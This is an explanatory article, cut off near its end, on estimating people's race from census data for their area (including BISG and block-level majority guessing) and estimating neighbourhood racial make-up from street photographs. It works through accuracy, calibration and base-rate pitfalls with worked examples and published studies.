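# Predicting a person's race from their neighbourhood: census data, street photographs, errors and ethics

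## What is being predicted, from what data, and why

Predicting a person's race from their neighbourhood means estimating, from an address, how likely it is that the person living there belongs to a given racial or ethnic group. The practice is largely American. The United States publishes population counts by race for very small areas, and it also keeps many records that omit race. An analyst finds the area around an address and treats each group's share of the residents as the probability that the person belongs to that group. The address then serves as a *proxy* for race, an observed fact used in place of an unobserved one. Analysts often add the person's name, usually with a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). Newer work estimates the racial make-up of whole neighbourhoods from street photographs.

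The technique has spread quickly in research. Albright and Gamboa-Arbelaez found in *Imputing Race* (2026) that citations to the three papers behind BISG more than tripled between 2020 and 2024. They link the growth to economists' shift from surveys, which record race, towards administrative and commercial files, which mostly don't.

### Why race is missing

Under *§ 1002.5 Rules concerning requests for information*, published by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator of consumer lending, a creditor "shall not inquire" about an applicant's race, colour, religion, national origin or sex. Home loans are the main exception, because regulators use the answers to monitor lenders' decisions and so require lenders to ask. Banks therefore have race data for mortgages but generally not for car loans or credit cards. Some small-business lending is also due to become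 an exception under a narrowed rule, with a compliance date of 1 January 2028 according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Narrows Small Business Lending Data Collection Requirements*. The regulation also allows for some guessing of race. A lender may ask about race to test its own compliance, but it must tell applicants that they need not answer and, where this applies, that it will fill in some missing answers from "visual observation or surname".

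The ban makes it harder for a lender to discriminate openly but also harder to detect discrimination, which is why regulators became early users of predicted race. The CFPB was using BISG in its fair-lending analysis by 2014.

Other records, such as tax returns, court files, credit-bureau records and mobile-phone location data, don't include race because they were collected for another purpose. Even when a form asks for race, people may leave the question blank. Li (2023), in *Can We Trust Race Prediction?*, started from 11.5 million loans made under the Paycheck Protection Program, the federal scheme that supported small businesses during the Covid-19 pandemic. Restricting the data to loans with a self-reported race and the name of a person rather than a firm left only 1.2 million combinations of name and ZIP code. Dropping the blanks doesn't solve the problem because, as Albright and Gamboa-Arbelaez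 point out, people who report their race differ economically from people who do not. It is better to link the file to another one that records race, as researchers have done by joining bank accounts to voter rolls, but cost and confidentiality law often rule this out.

Only six states, all in the South, collect race when people register to vote. Elsewhere, voting-rights analysts have to estimate people's race to compare turnout between Black and White citizens. Health agencies and researchers use predicted race to compare care and illness, including Covid-19 cases, between groups, and companies use it to look for disparities among their customers.

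### What counts as race

In nearly all of this work, a prediction is correct if it matches the person's self-reported race, the category they chose on a form. One of Li's models classed some borrowers with Punjabi and Vietnamese names as Asian, but they had described themselves as White. These predictions count as errors, even though many onlookers would have agreed with them.

Self-report is a fairly recent standard. From 1790 until 1950 census-takers wrote down the race they saw, and people began to answer for themselves in 1960, when the census moved to the post. Many administrative records still contain an official's impression, which depends on who the official is. Albright and Gamboa-Arbelaez cite evidence that mortgage lenders more often record a race different from the applicant's own answer when lender and applicant belong to different groups. This gap matters for studies of discrimination,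 because a landlord who turns away a prospective tenant acts on the race he perceives, and a prediction tuned to self-reports may miss it.

The race and ethnicity categories people can choose from also change. They come from Statistical Policy Directive 15, the White House Office of Management and Budget's (OMB) standard for federal data. The directive treats race and ethnicity as "sociopolitical constructs" and does not define them biologically. The table describes the directive's three versions, based on the Congressional Research Service's *Revisions to Statistical Policy Directive No. 15* (2026) and OMB's *Revisions to OMB's Statistical Policy Directive No. 15* (2024).

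| Version | Racial categories | Hispanic or Latino | People of mixed background |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | American Indian or Alaskan Native; Asian or Pacific Islander; Black; White | Separate ethnic category | One category, according to how their community recognised them |
| 1997 | As in 1977, with Native Hawaiian or Other Pacific Islander split from Asian | Separate ethnic category | May choose several |
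| 2024 | As in 1997, plus Middle Eastern or North African | One of seven categories in a single combined question | May choose several |

Changing the census form can change which racial group people are counted in. Between the 2010 and 2020 censuses, the share of Americans reporting two or more races rose from 2.9% to 10.2%. *Fight over race questions intensifies ahead of 2030 Census deadline* (Contreras, 2026) reports that the Census Bureau attributes a substantial part of that rise to better question design, coding and processing. The combined question of 2024 could also shift people between groups. Some commenters warned OMB that Afro-Latino respondents would tick only "Hispanic or Latino", whereas the older format asks about Hispanic origin and race separately.

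Adoption of the 2024 version has been delayed. The Office of Management and Budget (2025) confirmed that it remains in effect but moved the compliance deadline from March to September 2029, and then gave agencies until March 2027 to submit their plans (Office of Management and Budget, 2026). The Census Bureau had intended to use the new question in its large annual survey from 2027, but in May 2026 it decided to keep the 1997 standards (Talking Points Memo, *Census Bureau Quietly Scraps Plan for Improved Data Collection*, 2026). (A separate proposal would drop race from the 2030 census.) The 1997 standards count people of Middle Eastern or North African origin as White, so an analyst who relies on tables based on them cannot identify this group.

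Prediction methods usually simplify further by merging the two older questions on race and Hispanic origin. They count anyone who reports Hispanic origin as Hispanic, whatever their race, and sort everyone else into White, Black, Asian and Other. Many comparisons put American Indians and people of several races in "Other" because the available software cannot separate them.

Outside the United States, the method works only where the state publishes equivalent data. Britain's census records ethnic group, but France's does not, and French law restricts the collection of such data. An analyst in France therefore has to use nationality and country of birth, which do not identify the French-born grandchildren of immigrants.

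### Census areas, surveys and photographs

The Census Bureau divides the country into areas that nest inside one another. The smallest is the *block*, which typically has a street on each side and may hold a few dozen people or nobody. Several blocks make a *block group*, usually of 600 to 3,000 people, and several block groups make a *tract*, with about 4,000 on average. ZIP codes do not fit this scheme because the postal service draws them to deliver mail. The Bureau approximates them with about 33,000 "tabulation areas", which average about 10,000 residents.

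Analysts often settle for the ZIP code because it is already in the file. Finding someone's block or tract requires *geocoding* the full street address (converting it to a position on the map), which adds choices and errors. The address on file may also not be the person's home. The Paycheck Protection Program files give the location of the business, which may be far from where the owner lives, although Albright and Gamboa-Arbelaez cite earlier work in which home and business addresses gave similar results.

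The counts come from two sources. In the full census, the Census Bureau tries to count everyone once a decade, and it publishes race down to the block. For the American Community Survey (ACS), it questions a sample of households continuously to update the figures between censuses. Because of sampling error, the Bureau has to pool five years of answers for small areas, and it publishes no ACS data below the block group. The Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *"Data Privacy" Concerns Could Mean Less Race and Ethnicity Data* reports that the Bureau has postponed the 2025 ACS figures without giving a new date.

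Cars with roof-mounted cameras photograph public roads, and services such as Google Street View put the pictures online. A computer-vision model can relate what they show, such as buildings and parked vehicles, to census figures for the same area. The census remains the standard for judging the model's estimates, which describe the area as a whole.

### Why an address carries information

An address helps predict a person's race only because racial groups are spread unevenly across neighbourhoods. Suppose a city has 100,000 residents, 10,000 of them Black. If every district were 10% Black, knowing a person's district would not improve the prediction. But if 6,000 of the Black residents live in a southern district of 7,500 people, and the other 4,000 are scattered among the 92,500 people elsewhere, an address in the southern district raises the probability that a person is Black from 10% to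 80%. An address anywhere else lowers it to about 4%.

In the United States, residential separation is sharpest between Black and White people, which makes location especially useful for identifying Black people. Albright and Gamboa-Arbelaez found that ZIP code alone identified Black business owners better than surname alone, while surname worked better for Hispanic and Asian owners. Li ran a similar test on 200,000 borrowers, sampled to match the national racial mix. A model that used only first and last names identified 70.5% of Black borrowers, and adding the ZIP area raised this to 85.4%. For Hispanic borrowers, the rate rose only from 79.5% to 80.5%. Black and White Americans often share surnames, so location can help distinguish them when names don't, whereas a person with the surname Li is probably Asian wherever they live.

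Neighbourhood is therefore a strong signal of race in the imaginary city's southern district, but it is misleading for the 4,000 Black residents who live elsewhere, because each of them gets only about a 4% probability of being Black.

### How to score and use a probability

Predictions are *calibrated* if the probabilities match the actual proportions. In the imaginary city they do, since 80% of the people given an 80% chance of being Black are Black. Calibration is a weak test on its own, because a method that ignored addresses and gave every resident a 10% chance, the share of Black residents in the whole city, would also pass.

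Many uses require a label rather than a probability. *Thresholding* assigns each person the group with the highest probability, or any group whose probability passes a set level. Here it labels all 7,500 residents of the southern district, and no one else, as Black. *Precision* is the share of those labels that are correct, 6,000 out of 7,500, or 80%. *Recall* is the share of the group that receives the label, 6,000 out of 10,000, or 60%. Researchers often combine the two into an F1 score, their harmonic mean, which is 0.69 here.

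The labels also undercount Black residents, giving 7,500 where there are 10,000. Members of a minority who live among the majority are given the majority's label, and too few errors go the other way to offset this. The same bias appears in real data, where every method that Albright and Gamboa-Arbelaez used to label business owners produced too many White owners and too few Black ones. Some analysts set a stricter threshold, such as 80%, and mark everyone below it as unknown, which increases precision but reduces coverage.

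*Weighting* avoids labelling individuals. Each southern resident counts as 0.8 of a Black person and every other resident as about 0.04, which brings the total back to 10,000. The analyst can no longer say which residents are Black, so precision and recall lose their ordinary meaning.

### Three separate questions

Readers can easily confuse one use of these figures with another. The racial make-up of an area is a matter of counting. A census table can show that the southern district is 80% Black, and a set of photographs can show this less directly.

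Using the district's 80% as the probability for a resident who applies for a loan also assumes that applicants have the same racial mix as the district. If a lender's local customers were mostly White newcomers, that estimate would be badly wrong even if the table were perfectly accurate.

Accurately estimating a *disparity*, or difference in outcomes between groups, requires more than well-calibrated probabilities. Suppose the lender approves Black applicants from the south less often than Black applicants from the rest of the city. The estimate gives more weight to the southern applicants because they have higher predicted probabilities of being Black, so it can misstate the disparity.

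Success at one of these tasks is poor evidence of success at another. Albright and Gamboa-Arbelaez compared seven methods on 267,212 pandemic loans. A version of BISG that adds first names had the best F1 scores for both Black and White owners. But it ranked last at estimating the difference between Black and Hispanic owners in how often they borrowed from online "Fintech" lenders, and it got the direction of the difference wrong.

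## Estimating one person's race from the census table for their area

The simplest prediction needs only an address and a census table, and takes each group's share of an area's residents as the probability for anyone who lives there. In symbols,

P(R = r | G = g) = N(r, g) / N(g),

where R is the person's race, G is the area they live in, N(r, g) is the number of residents of area g who belong to group r, and N(g) is the number of all its residents. Thresholding then gives everyone in the area the label of its largest group.

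Most analysts now treat this share as a starting point and adjust it for the person's name. *Statistical Assessments of Representational Reforms* (2026), a study of voters in Los Angeles, makes this adjustment using census counts for blocks or tracts. Analysts can also use the share alone when names don't help. *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics With Probabilistic Protected Features* (2023) predicted the race of voters in six states and used only the block group's shares for the roughly 18% whose first name and surname were both too rare for the name tables.

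The CFPB's *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity* (2014) describes the choices the regulator made in applying this method. If its mapping software found the exact building, the CFPB used the table for the block group, or for the tract if nobody lived in that block group. If the software found only the street or the ZIP code, the CFPB used the much larger ZIP area. It counted only adults. It spread people who answered "Some Other Race" on the census across the remaining groups, because the federal standard has no such category.

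### A town of ten blocks

Suppose a town has ten blocks of 100 people. Eight blocks each have 90 White and 10 Black residents, and the other two each have 20 White and 80 Black residents.

| | Eight mostly White blocks | Two mostly Black blocks | Whole town |
|---|---|---|---|
| White residents | 720 | 40 | 760 |
| Black residents | 80 | 160 | 240 |
| Each resident's probability of being Black | 10% | 80% | – |
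| Label for everyone | White | Black | – |
| Correct labels | 720 of 800 | 160 of 200 | 880 of 1,000 |

Labelling each resident with the majority race of their block is correct for 88% of the town. It is correct for 95% of White residents (720 of 760) but only 67% of Black residents (160 of 240), because the rule mislabels anyone who is outnumbered on their own block, and Black residents are more often in that position.

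The probabilities are still calibrated. Of the 800 people with a 10% chance of being Black, 80 are Black, and of the 200 people with an 80% chance, 160 are. This is because the analyst is predicting the race of the same people the census counted. But calibrated probabilities don't identify which 80 people on the mostly White blocks are Black. Labelling everyone with their block's majority race is wrong for those 80 people and for the 40 White residents of the mostly Black blocks. These 120 people are all the residents whose race differs from that of most of their neighbours. Better census data would not reduce these errors, because the table is already exact.

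The analyst could instead draw each label at random, in proportion to the block's shares, so that about one in ten residents of a mostly White block is labelled Black. On average, this gives the right total of 240 Black residents and correctly labels about 16 of the 120 outnumbered residents. But it also mislabels about 104 people whom the majority rule labels correctly, so overall accuracy falls to 79%.

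### The majority rule on the 2010 census

Francis applied the majority rule to the whole country in *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack* (2022). He took the idea from Ruggles and Van Riper's *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment* (2021), which used the fact that, on average, 78% of people belong to the largest group on their block. Francis was arguing with the Census Bureau about privacy, but his results also show how accurately an address alone predicts a person's race.

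Francis used two versions of the 2010 block tables, which the Census Bureau had altered in different ways before publication to protect confidentiality. For the original release, the Bureau swapped some households between areas. It later prepared a second version by adding random noise to the counts, the method it adopted for 2020. Francis made his predictions from the noisy version and treated the swapped version as the truth. He included only people of voting age.

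For each block, he found the most common combination of race and Hispanic origin and assigned it to everyone living there, even if that group made up less than half of the block. The census allows 126 such combinations because people can choose several races, so this is harder than predicting the four or six groups that most methods use. To calculate the precision of the guess, he divided the group's count in the swapped data by the number of adults on the block. If the group had fewer than five people, he set the precision to zero. He considered five a reasonable privacy threshold because a guess about a smaller group comes close to singling people out.

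The guess had an average precision of 75% for 98% of people. For 23% of people the precision was at least 95%, and for 11% it was virtually 100%, because every adult on their block had given the same answers. Perfect guesses were still possible on many blocks when Francis raised the minimum block size from five people to 20. These percentages of people show how many get a guess of that precision, although Francis calls them "recall". He does not report recall for each racial group.

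The 75% is an average over blocks that differ widely in racial mix. Guesses are nearly certain for 23% of people, and for everyone else they are right about two times in three on average. The table shows how mixed each block is, so an analyst can tell in advance which guesses are more reliable.

Noise made almost no difference to the results, except on blocks of nine people or fewer. It can change which group appears largest only where two groups are nearly equal, and the loss of precision is then small. If a block has 51 people of one group and 49 of another, and noise reverses their order, precision falls from 51% to 49%.

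Treating swapped data as the truth is a more serious weakness. Abowd and Hawes (2022), in *Confidentiality Protection in the 2020 US Census of Population and Housing*, explain that the Bureau swapped some households with nearby ones that had the same number of people and of adults. It was more likely to pick households on small blocks and households unlike the rest of their block. The adult total for each block therefore stayed exact, but swapping can make a block look more uniform than it was. Francis argues that swapping rarely alters the count of the largest group, though he can't be sure because the Bureau keeps the details secret. He accepts that the near-perfect scores on the smallest blocks do not reflect reality. Jarmin, Abowd and colleagues (2023), in *An In-Depth Examination of Requirements for Disclosure Risk Assessment*, write that because of the secrecy, users were generally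 unaware that the Bureau had modified the data.

In *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (2023), Census Bureau researchers compared the majority guess with the unswapped confidential records of 268 million people of all ages. The guess was right for 76.6% of them, which is close enough to Francis's 75% to suggest that swapping did not much distort his average. Random guessing in proportion to each block's racial shares was right for 66.3%.

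The researchers also separated people who belonged to their block's largest group from people who did not. For people outside the largest group, the majority guess was almost never right, whatever the size of the block, and proportional guessing was right about 16% of the time. These national census results are similar to those for the ten-block town, where the figures are zero and 13%.

### Block, tract or ZIP code

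If the counts are exact and current, using smaller areas never makes the labels less accurate overall. Suppose the town's ten blocks formed one tract and the analyst had only the tract's table. Everyone would be given a 24% chance of being Black and labelled White. Accuracy would drop from 88% to 76%, and every Black resident would be mislabelled. The block tables give better results because the analyst can label residents Black on the two blocks where most people are Black.

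Real counts are less reliable, especially for small areas. The average block had 29 residents in 2010, or about 50 excluding empty blocks. When Francis compared the noisy counts with the swapped ones, the differences had a standard deviation of 2.8 people on the smallest blocks and 4.0 on the largest. An error of three people would change the 10% on one of the town's mostly White blocks to 7% or 13%, but would barely affect the percentage in a tract of 4,000 people.

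A table for a small area can also give a person's actual race a predicted chance of zero. The Bureau's researchers give the example of a block with nine White residents and one Asian resident. Without the Asian resident's own answer, the table would show only nine White people, and the predicted chance that this person is Asian would be zero. The same can happen to anyone who moves in after the census, because the table does not include them. Testing a table on the people it counted therefore somewhat overstates its accuracy for very small blocks.

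*Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (2023) compares four sizes of area, using surnames as well as location. The share of people whose most probable group was correct rose as the areas shrank:

| Area | Correct labels |
|---|---|
| County | 76.2% |
| ZIP code area | 78.4% |
| Tract | 78.5% |
| Block | 79.6% |

The four rows differ by less than four percentage points, and ZIP codes did almost as well as tracts. But all four rows also rely partly on surnames, so the choice of area probably matters more when the analyst has only an address.

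The ranking changed when the researchers scored the probabilities themselves using a logarithmic score, which averages the logarithm of the probability given to each person's true group. This score heavily penalises confident mistakes, and a single probability of zero for a true group makes it infinitely bad. Blocks did worse than tracts on this measure. The researchers think this is probably because census errors matter more in small places, and newer methods are designed to allow for those errors. On this evidence, blocks are better for assigning labels, while tracts are safer for using the probabilities directly unless the method corrects for errors in the counts.

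### Full census or survey

The full census is also out of date for most of the time it is in use. Suppose that after census day 40 Black residents leave one of the town's mostly Black blocks and 40 White people replace them. The block now has 60 White and 40 Black residents, but the old table still gives each of them an 80% chance of being Black, and the majority label is wrong for 60 of the 100. The table also has no racial shares for new housing on a block that was empty on census day.

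For small areas, the American Community Survey is only modestly newer than the 2020 census. The latest five-year edition is for 2024 and was published in 2026, according to *Census*, a guide from Geocodio, a company that attaches census data to addresses. Its answers were collected from 2020 to 2024, so on average they are about two years newer than the census. They will only partly reflect a neighbourhood's rapid change in 2023.

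Census tables based on a survey have sampling error. Suppose the survey has answers from 40 households in a block group where 10% of households are Black, and everyone in a household has the same race. The standard error of the estimated share is √(0.1 × 0.9 / 40), or 4.7 percentage points, so the published figure could easily be 5% or 15%. If the true share were 5%, the sample would have a 13% chance of containing no Black households, and the table would then give every Black resident a zero probability of being Black.

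Sampling error also worsens calibration. Some block groups have the highest or lowest estimated shares only by chance, and their true shares tend to be closer to the average. Probabilities near 0% are therefore too low and those near 100% too high. Analysts can reduce this error by blending each block group's figures with those of the surrounding tract or county, but doing so blurs real differences between neighbouring streets.

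The full census count is usually the better choice for a settled neighbourhood, and the Los Angeles study still relied on it in 2026. The survey is worth using where many people have moved since the last census, preferably at tract level, where the samples are larger.

### People who are not typical of their area

The CFPB used 190,435 mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012 in which applicants had reported their race to test how much it matters that loan applicants differ from other residents of their area. It used the 2010 census, so the counts were recent. It tested location alone as well as its combined method, and added up the applicants' probabilities to estimate each group's share.

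| Group | Reported share | Share estimated from location | Correlation with reported race | Chance of ranking a member above a non-member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 82.9% | 78.6% | 0.54 | 84% |
| Black | 6.2% | 8.1% | 0.58 | 90% |
| Hispanic | 5.8% | 7.2% | 0.45 | 84% |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 4.5% | 4.8% | 0.38 | 84% |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.05 | 66% |
| Multiracial | 0.4% | 1.0% | 0.03 | 60% |

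The last column gives the chance that a random member of the group is assigned a higher probability of belonging to it than a random non-member. Random guessing would give 50%. Location is best at distinguishing Black applicants from others and is nearly useless for American Indian and multiracial applicants, who seldom make up a large share of any one area. The *Race and Ethnicity Demographics White Paper* reports the same pattern from other studies.

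Estimates based on location also overstated every minority group, counting about 30% too many Black applicants. The CFPB's explanation is that mortgage applicants are Whiter than the population. In 2010, 12% of American adults were Black, but only 6% of mortgage applicants were. Using applicants' locations lowered the estimate from 12% to 8.1%, about two-thirds of the way to the reported 6.2%. The remaining gap suggests that applicants also tend to be Whiter than their own neighbours, which a table of all residents cannot show.

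Suppose that on every block of the ten-block town, 20% of White residents and 10% of Black residents apply to a bank. The bank receives 152 White and 24 Black applicants, but adding up the block probabilities gives 34 Black applicants. On the mostly Black blocks, 16 of the 24 applicants are Black, which is 67% rather than the 80% in the table. On the mostly White blocks, 5% of applicants are Black, half the share in the table. The probabilities are therefore wrong for applicants on every block, even though they are perfectly calibrated for residents.

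If the analyst knows how often each group applies, they can correct the estimate by multiplying each group's count by its application rate before working out the shares. *A calibrated BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation* (2023) makes a similar adjustment for voters in Florida and North Carolina, fitting the census figures to the population of registered voters before predicting anyone's race. Both states record race at registration, so the researchers could check the results. Elsewhere an analyst would need an outside estimate of the voters' racial mix, and the researchers found that survey estimates differ from the race recorded on the voter lists. The adjustment is even harder for a car lender, which has no record of its customers' race to adjust to.

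## Estimating a neighbourhood's racial make-up from street photographs

Census tables give an area's racial make-up directly, but they become outdated between counts. In 2017 Gebru, Krause and colleagues, a group based at Stanford University, sought more current figures in *Using deep learning and Google Street View to estimate the demographic makeup*. They estimated racial shares, income, education and voting in American cities from the cars visible in Street View photographs. They argued that using existing photographs would be cheaper and faster than the American Community Survey, which costs about $250 million a year and reports on places with fewer than 65,000 people with a lag of about two and a half years. Their estimates were for whole areas only, and even a perfect figure for an area would not reveal the race of any one resident.

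### Counting the cars

Gebru and colleagues chose 200 cities, the two largest in each state and the next 100 largest in the country. According to their preprint, they laid a grid of points 25 metres apart over a square 20 kilometres wide in each city. They kept only the points near a road and downloaded six photographs for each, facing different directions. They ended up with about 50 million images, most of them collected in 2013.

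The researchers then used an older type of detector to find cars because it could finish in two weeks, although its most accurate version would have taken two months. It found 22 million vehicles, about 32% of all those in the 200 cities.

A second program, an image-recognition neural network, sorted the vehicles into 2,657 types. A type is a group of cars that look the same from outside, such as one version of a Honda Accord over a few model years. The network learned from about 313,000 pictures on car-sales websites and from Street View cars that 110 hired experts had labelled over about 2,000 hours.

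The network picked exactly the right type for 33% of cars, which is far better than chance with 2,657 options, and many of the errors were small. Mistaking one trim of a 2001 Accord for another does not harm a study of neighbourhoods, though mistaking a 2012 BMW for a 1996 Accord does. In a companion paper, *Fine-Grained Car Detection for Visual Census Estimation*, Gebru, Krause and colleagues (2017) report that the network got the make right for 66% of cars, the country of manufacture for 84%, and whether the car was American or foreign for 88%.

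The researchers also avoided relying on the network's single best guess. They added up probabilities:

expected number of cars of type c = Σ P(car) × P(type c, if it is a car),

where the sum runs over every spot in the photographs that the detector had marked as a possible car. If a spot has a 90% chance of being a car, and a car there has a 50% chance of being a Honda Civic, it adds 0.45 of a Civic to the area's total. This is the same idea as weighting people by their predicted race instead of labelling them.

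The researchers checked their vehicle counts against registrations in three Massachusetts cities. For 25 of the 30 most common makes, the correlation across ZIP codes was above 0.5. The correlation for the national mix of makes was 0.97, so the counts seem reliable for large areas but rather noisy for small ones.

### From cars to racial shares

Gebru and colleagues summarised the cars in each city, ZIP code and voting precinct with 88 numbers. Of these, 58 are the shares of cars from each make, 11 the shares of each body type, seven the shares from each country of manufacture and five the shares from each range of model years. The last seven include the average price, the fuel economy and the number of cars per photograph.

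They then fitted a logistic regression, a model that gives each of the 88 numbers a weight and turns the weighted total into a share between 0% and 100%. The shares for the racial groups in each area had to add up to 100%. The correct answers came from the 2008–2012 American Community Survey. They trained the model only on counties whose names begin with A, B or C, which contained 35 of the cities and about 15% of the ZIP codes. They tested it on the other 165 cities, using no survey data from those places to make the estimates.

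Holding out whole counties is a stricter test than holding out random ZIP codes, because a random ZIP code usually has neighbours in the training data. The separation is still incomplete, since Oakland and Fremont are in Alameda County, which was used for training, while nearby San Jose is in Santa Clara County, which was used for testing.

In the model's weights, Hondas and Toyotas were most strongly associated with Asian neighbourhoods. Chryslers, Buicks and Oldsmobiles were associated with Black neighbourhoods, and pickup trucks, Volkswagens and Aston Martins with White neighbourhoods.

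The model used coarser racial categories than most name-and-address methods. According to the preprint, it estimated the shares of people who reported being White alone, Black alone or Asian alone. It did not estimate a Hispanic share, so Hispanic residents were counted under whatever race they had reported. The estimates therefore do not show that most residents of San Antonio, the city that supplied the most images, are Hispanic.

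### What a correlation leaves out

Gebru and colleagues judged their estimates mainly by how well they correlated with the survey. Across the 165 test cities, the correlations were 0.87 for the Asian share, 0.81 for the Black share and 0.77 for the White share. In their text, they give ZIP code results for race for only one city, Seattle, with correlations of 0.77 for the Asian share, 0.58 for the Black share and 0.84 for the White share.

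A correlation measures whether the estimates rise and fall with the true figures, but not how far off they are. Suppose four ZIP codes are 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% Black, and a model estimates 25%, 30%, 35% and 40%. The correlation is a perfect 1.0, but the estimates are off by 7.5 percentage points on average, and the first is two and a half times the true figure.

It also helps to know how well a lazier method would do. The laziest is to give every area the overall average. If r is the correlation, then even after the best possible rescaling of the estimates, their typical (root-mean-square) error is √(1 − r²) times the error of that lazy guess. Applied to the study's correlations, the formula gives these results:

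| Group | Correlation across cities | Share of the lazy guess's error that remains | Correlation across Seattle ZIP codes | Share of the lazy guess's error that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 0.87 | 49% | 0.77 | 64% |
| Black | 0.81 | 59% | 0.58 | 81% |
| White | 0.77 | 64% | 0.84 | 54% |

For the Black share in Seattle, using 22 million cars and 88 features reduces the error by less than a fifth compared with using the city average for every ZIP code. The percentages are a best case, because they assume a rescaling that the real estimates did not have. The Seattle figures are also uncertain, because the significance levels in the paper imply only about 30 ZIP codes. With so few, a correlation of 0.58 has a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.28 to 0.78.

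The test also could not show the advantage that motivated the study, which was estimates "in close to real time", because Gebru and colleagues trained and scored the model on survey answers from 2008 to 2012. A model can match old survey figures without detecting any change since then. To show that photographs give more current estimates, a researcher would need to use pictures taken before a later census's results came out, and predict those results more accurately than the last published table does.

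### Sedans, pickups and the base rate

The study's best-known result is about voting. Gebru and colleagues write that if someone driving through a city sees more sedans than pickup trucks, the city has an 88% chance of voting Democratic in the next presidential election, and if they see more pickups, it has an 82% chance of voting Republican. They got these figures by counting test cities. Of the cities with more sedans, 88% had given Barack Obama more votes than John McCain in 2008, so the rule describes a past election rather than forecasting the next one.

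Whether 88% is impressive depends on how many of these cities voted Democratic overall. Big cities lean Democratic, and according to the preprint, Obama won most of the precincts in the data. The researchers do not give the number of cities where sedans were ahead, but if the share of such cities is p, their two percentages imply that 0.88p + 0.18(1 − p) of all the cities voted Democratic and that the rule is right in 0.88p + 0.82(1 − p) of them.

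| Cities with more sedans | Cities that voted Democratic | Rule is right | Always guessing "Democratic" is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 53% | 85% | 53% |
| 80% | 74% | 87% | 74% |
| 95% | 85% | 88% | 85% |

The rule beats the constant guess in every row, but its lead shrinks from 32 percentage points to 3. The two headline percentages would be the same in all three cases.

Some of the base rates are known for precincts. In Gilbert, Arizona, the full model classified 58 of 60 precincts correctly, or 97%. Only two of the 60 were Democratic, and the model identified one of them. Calling every precinct Republican would also have given 58 correct answers. In Birmingham, Alabama, the model classified 87 of 105 precincts correctly, or 83%. The paper describes the city as 23% Republican. If that is also the share of Republican precincts, calling them all Democratic would be about 77% accurate,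 so the car data would improve accuracy only a little.

Estimates of racial shares have the same problem. In a mostly White city, a model that labels every neighbourhood "mostly White" can score well while getting every other neighbourhood wrong.

### Racial shares in later work

The most recent test on racial shares appears to be *Learning Neighborhood Representation from Multi-Modal Multi-Graph* (2021), in which Huang, Wang and colleagues estimated the White share of 1,294 census tracts in Chicago, with about 50 Street View images for each. They used a neural network to summarise each photograph's appearance as a list of numbers, rather than counting cars, and combined these summaries with the text of Yelp listings for local businesses. Some versions also used the distance between tracts, or trips between them recorded by mobile phones. A regression then related the summaries to the survey's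 figures.

They scored the results by R², the share of the variation between tracts that a model accounts for. A score of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than predicting the average for every tract, and a negative score is worse than that. They also reported the average error, which a correlation doesn't show. The table shows their linear regression results.

| Data used | R² for White share | Average error, in percentage points |
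|---|---|---|
| Photographs and business listings | 0.47 | 19 |
| Phone trips only | 0.48 | 18 |
| Photographs, listings and distance between tracts | 0.63 | 15 |
| Photographs, listings and phone trips | 0.74 | 13 |

An average error of 19 points is large enough that a tract that is half White could easily come out as 31% or 69% White. The first row comes from an earlier method, *Urban2Vec* (2020), which generally did much better with photographs and listings together than with either alone. Photographs by themselves would therefore probably do worse than 0.47.

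The second row is a bigger problem for the photographic approach, because a model that used only data on where people travelled did as well as one that used pictures and business listings. Adding the distance between tracts also helped a great deal, as expected in a segregated city, where neighbouring tracts are usually similar. The version with phone trips was still off by 13 points on average, and replacing the linear regression with a random forest, a more flexible model, cut this to 11. The paper lists an error of only 6 points for a random forest that also used distance, but this may be a misprint, since the same number appears next to it for the poverty rate. In any case, an analyst in Chicago could have looked up every tract's White share in the survey that supplied the training answers.

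### Asking a vision-language model

Since about 2023, researchers have increasingly used vision-language models, which accept pictures and a written question and answer in words, so they no longer need to build a special car detector. The two large recent projects of this kind measure things other than race, but they give an idea of how much such models can infer about residents from photographs of a street.

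*CityLens* (Liu, Pang and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 of these models on 11 measures in 17 cities around the world. The measures included house prices, public transport use, violent crime, mental health and the share of residents with a degree. Each area had one satellite image and ten street photographs. In one test, the models scored every photograph on 13 visible features, such as greenery, vehicles and façades, and a regression predicted the measure from the average scores. This design is similar to the 2017 one, but uses 13 general features instead of 88 facts about cars.

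Accuracy depended heavily on the measure being predicted. The best R² from a vision-language model was 0.59 for building height and 0.57 for public transport use, but only 0.31 for the share of residents with a degree and 0.25 for mental health. Averaged over all 11 measures, the 17 models scored between 0.14 and 0.34, while UrbanVLP, an older kind of model built for city images, scored 0.42. When Liu and colleagues asked the models for the figure directly, many answers clustered around the city average, and many R² scores were below zero. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and stronger ones may predict more accurately from the same pictures.

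A system trained for a single task did better. In *Perceiving exposure segregation with open urban imagery*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) built VISAGE to estimate how much people of different incomes mix in a neighbourhood. Their index is 0 if an area's visitors come equally from the city's four income quartiles, and 1 if they all come from the same quartile. The true values came from mobile-phone records for 2019. A language model first processed research on cities and listed 44 visible cues that might matter, such as high fences, vacant lots and street trees. A second model searched satellite and street images for these cues, and a third, trained on the results, estimated the index.

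Across 10,030 communities in 31 metropolitan areas, the estimates had a correlation of 0.77 with the phone data. By the formula above, their error was still at least 64% of the error from guessing the average for every community. High fences and purely residential blocks were associated with less mixing, and open public spaces and shops with more. Individual cues were weak, with a correlation of only 0.16 between vacant or abandoned property and the predicted index.

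VISAGE concerns the incomes of the people who pass through an area, many of whom live elsewhere. It does not estimate race, and its result cannot be used as an estimate of race, because two neighbourhoods can have the same income mix and very different racial make-ups.

### Do the photographs add anything?

These scores don't show whether the photographs are needed. Tan (2026) examined this in *Seeing the City or Recognizing the Place?* for seven features of cities, including population and house prices. He compared the estimates three small vision-language models made from photographs alone with those an analyst could make without photographs, from public records or figures for nearby places.

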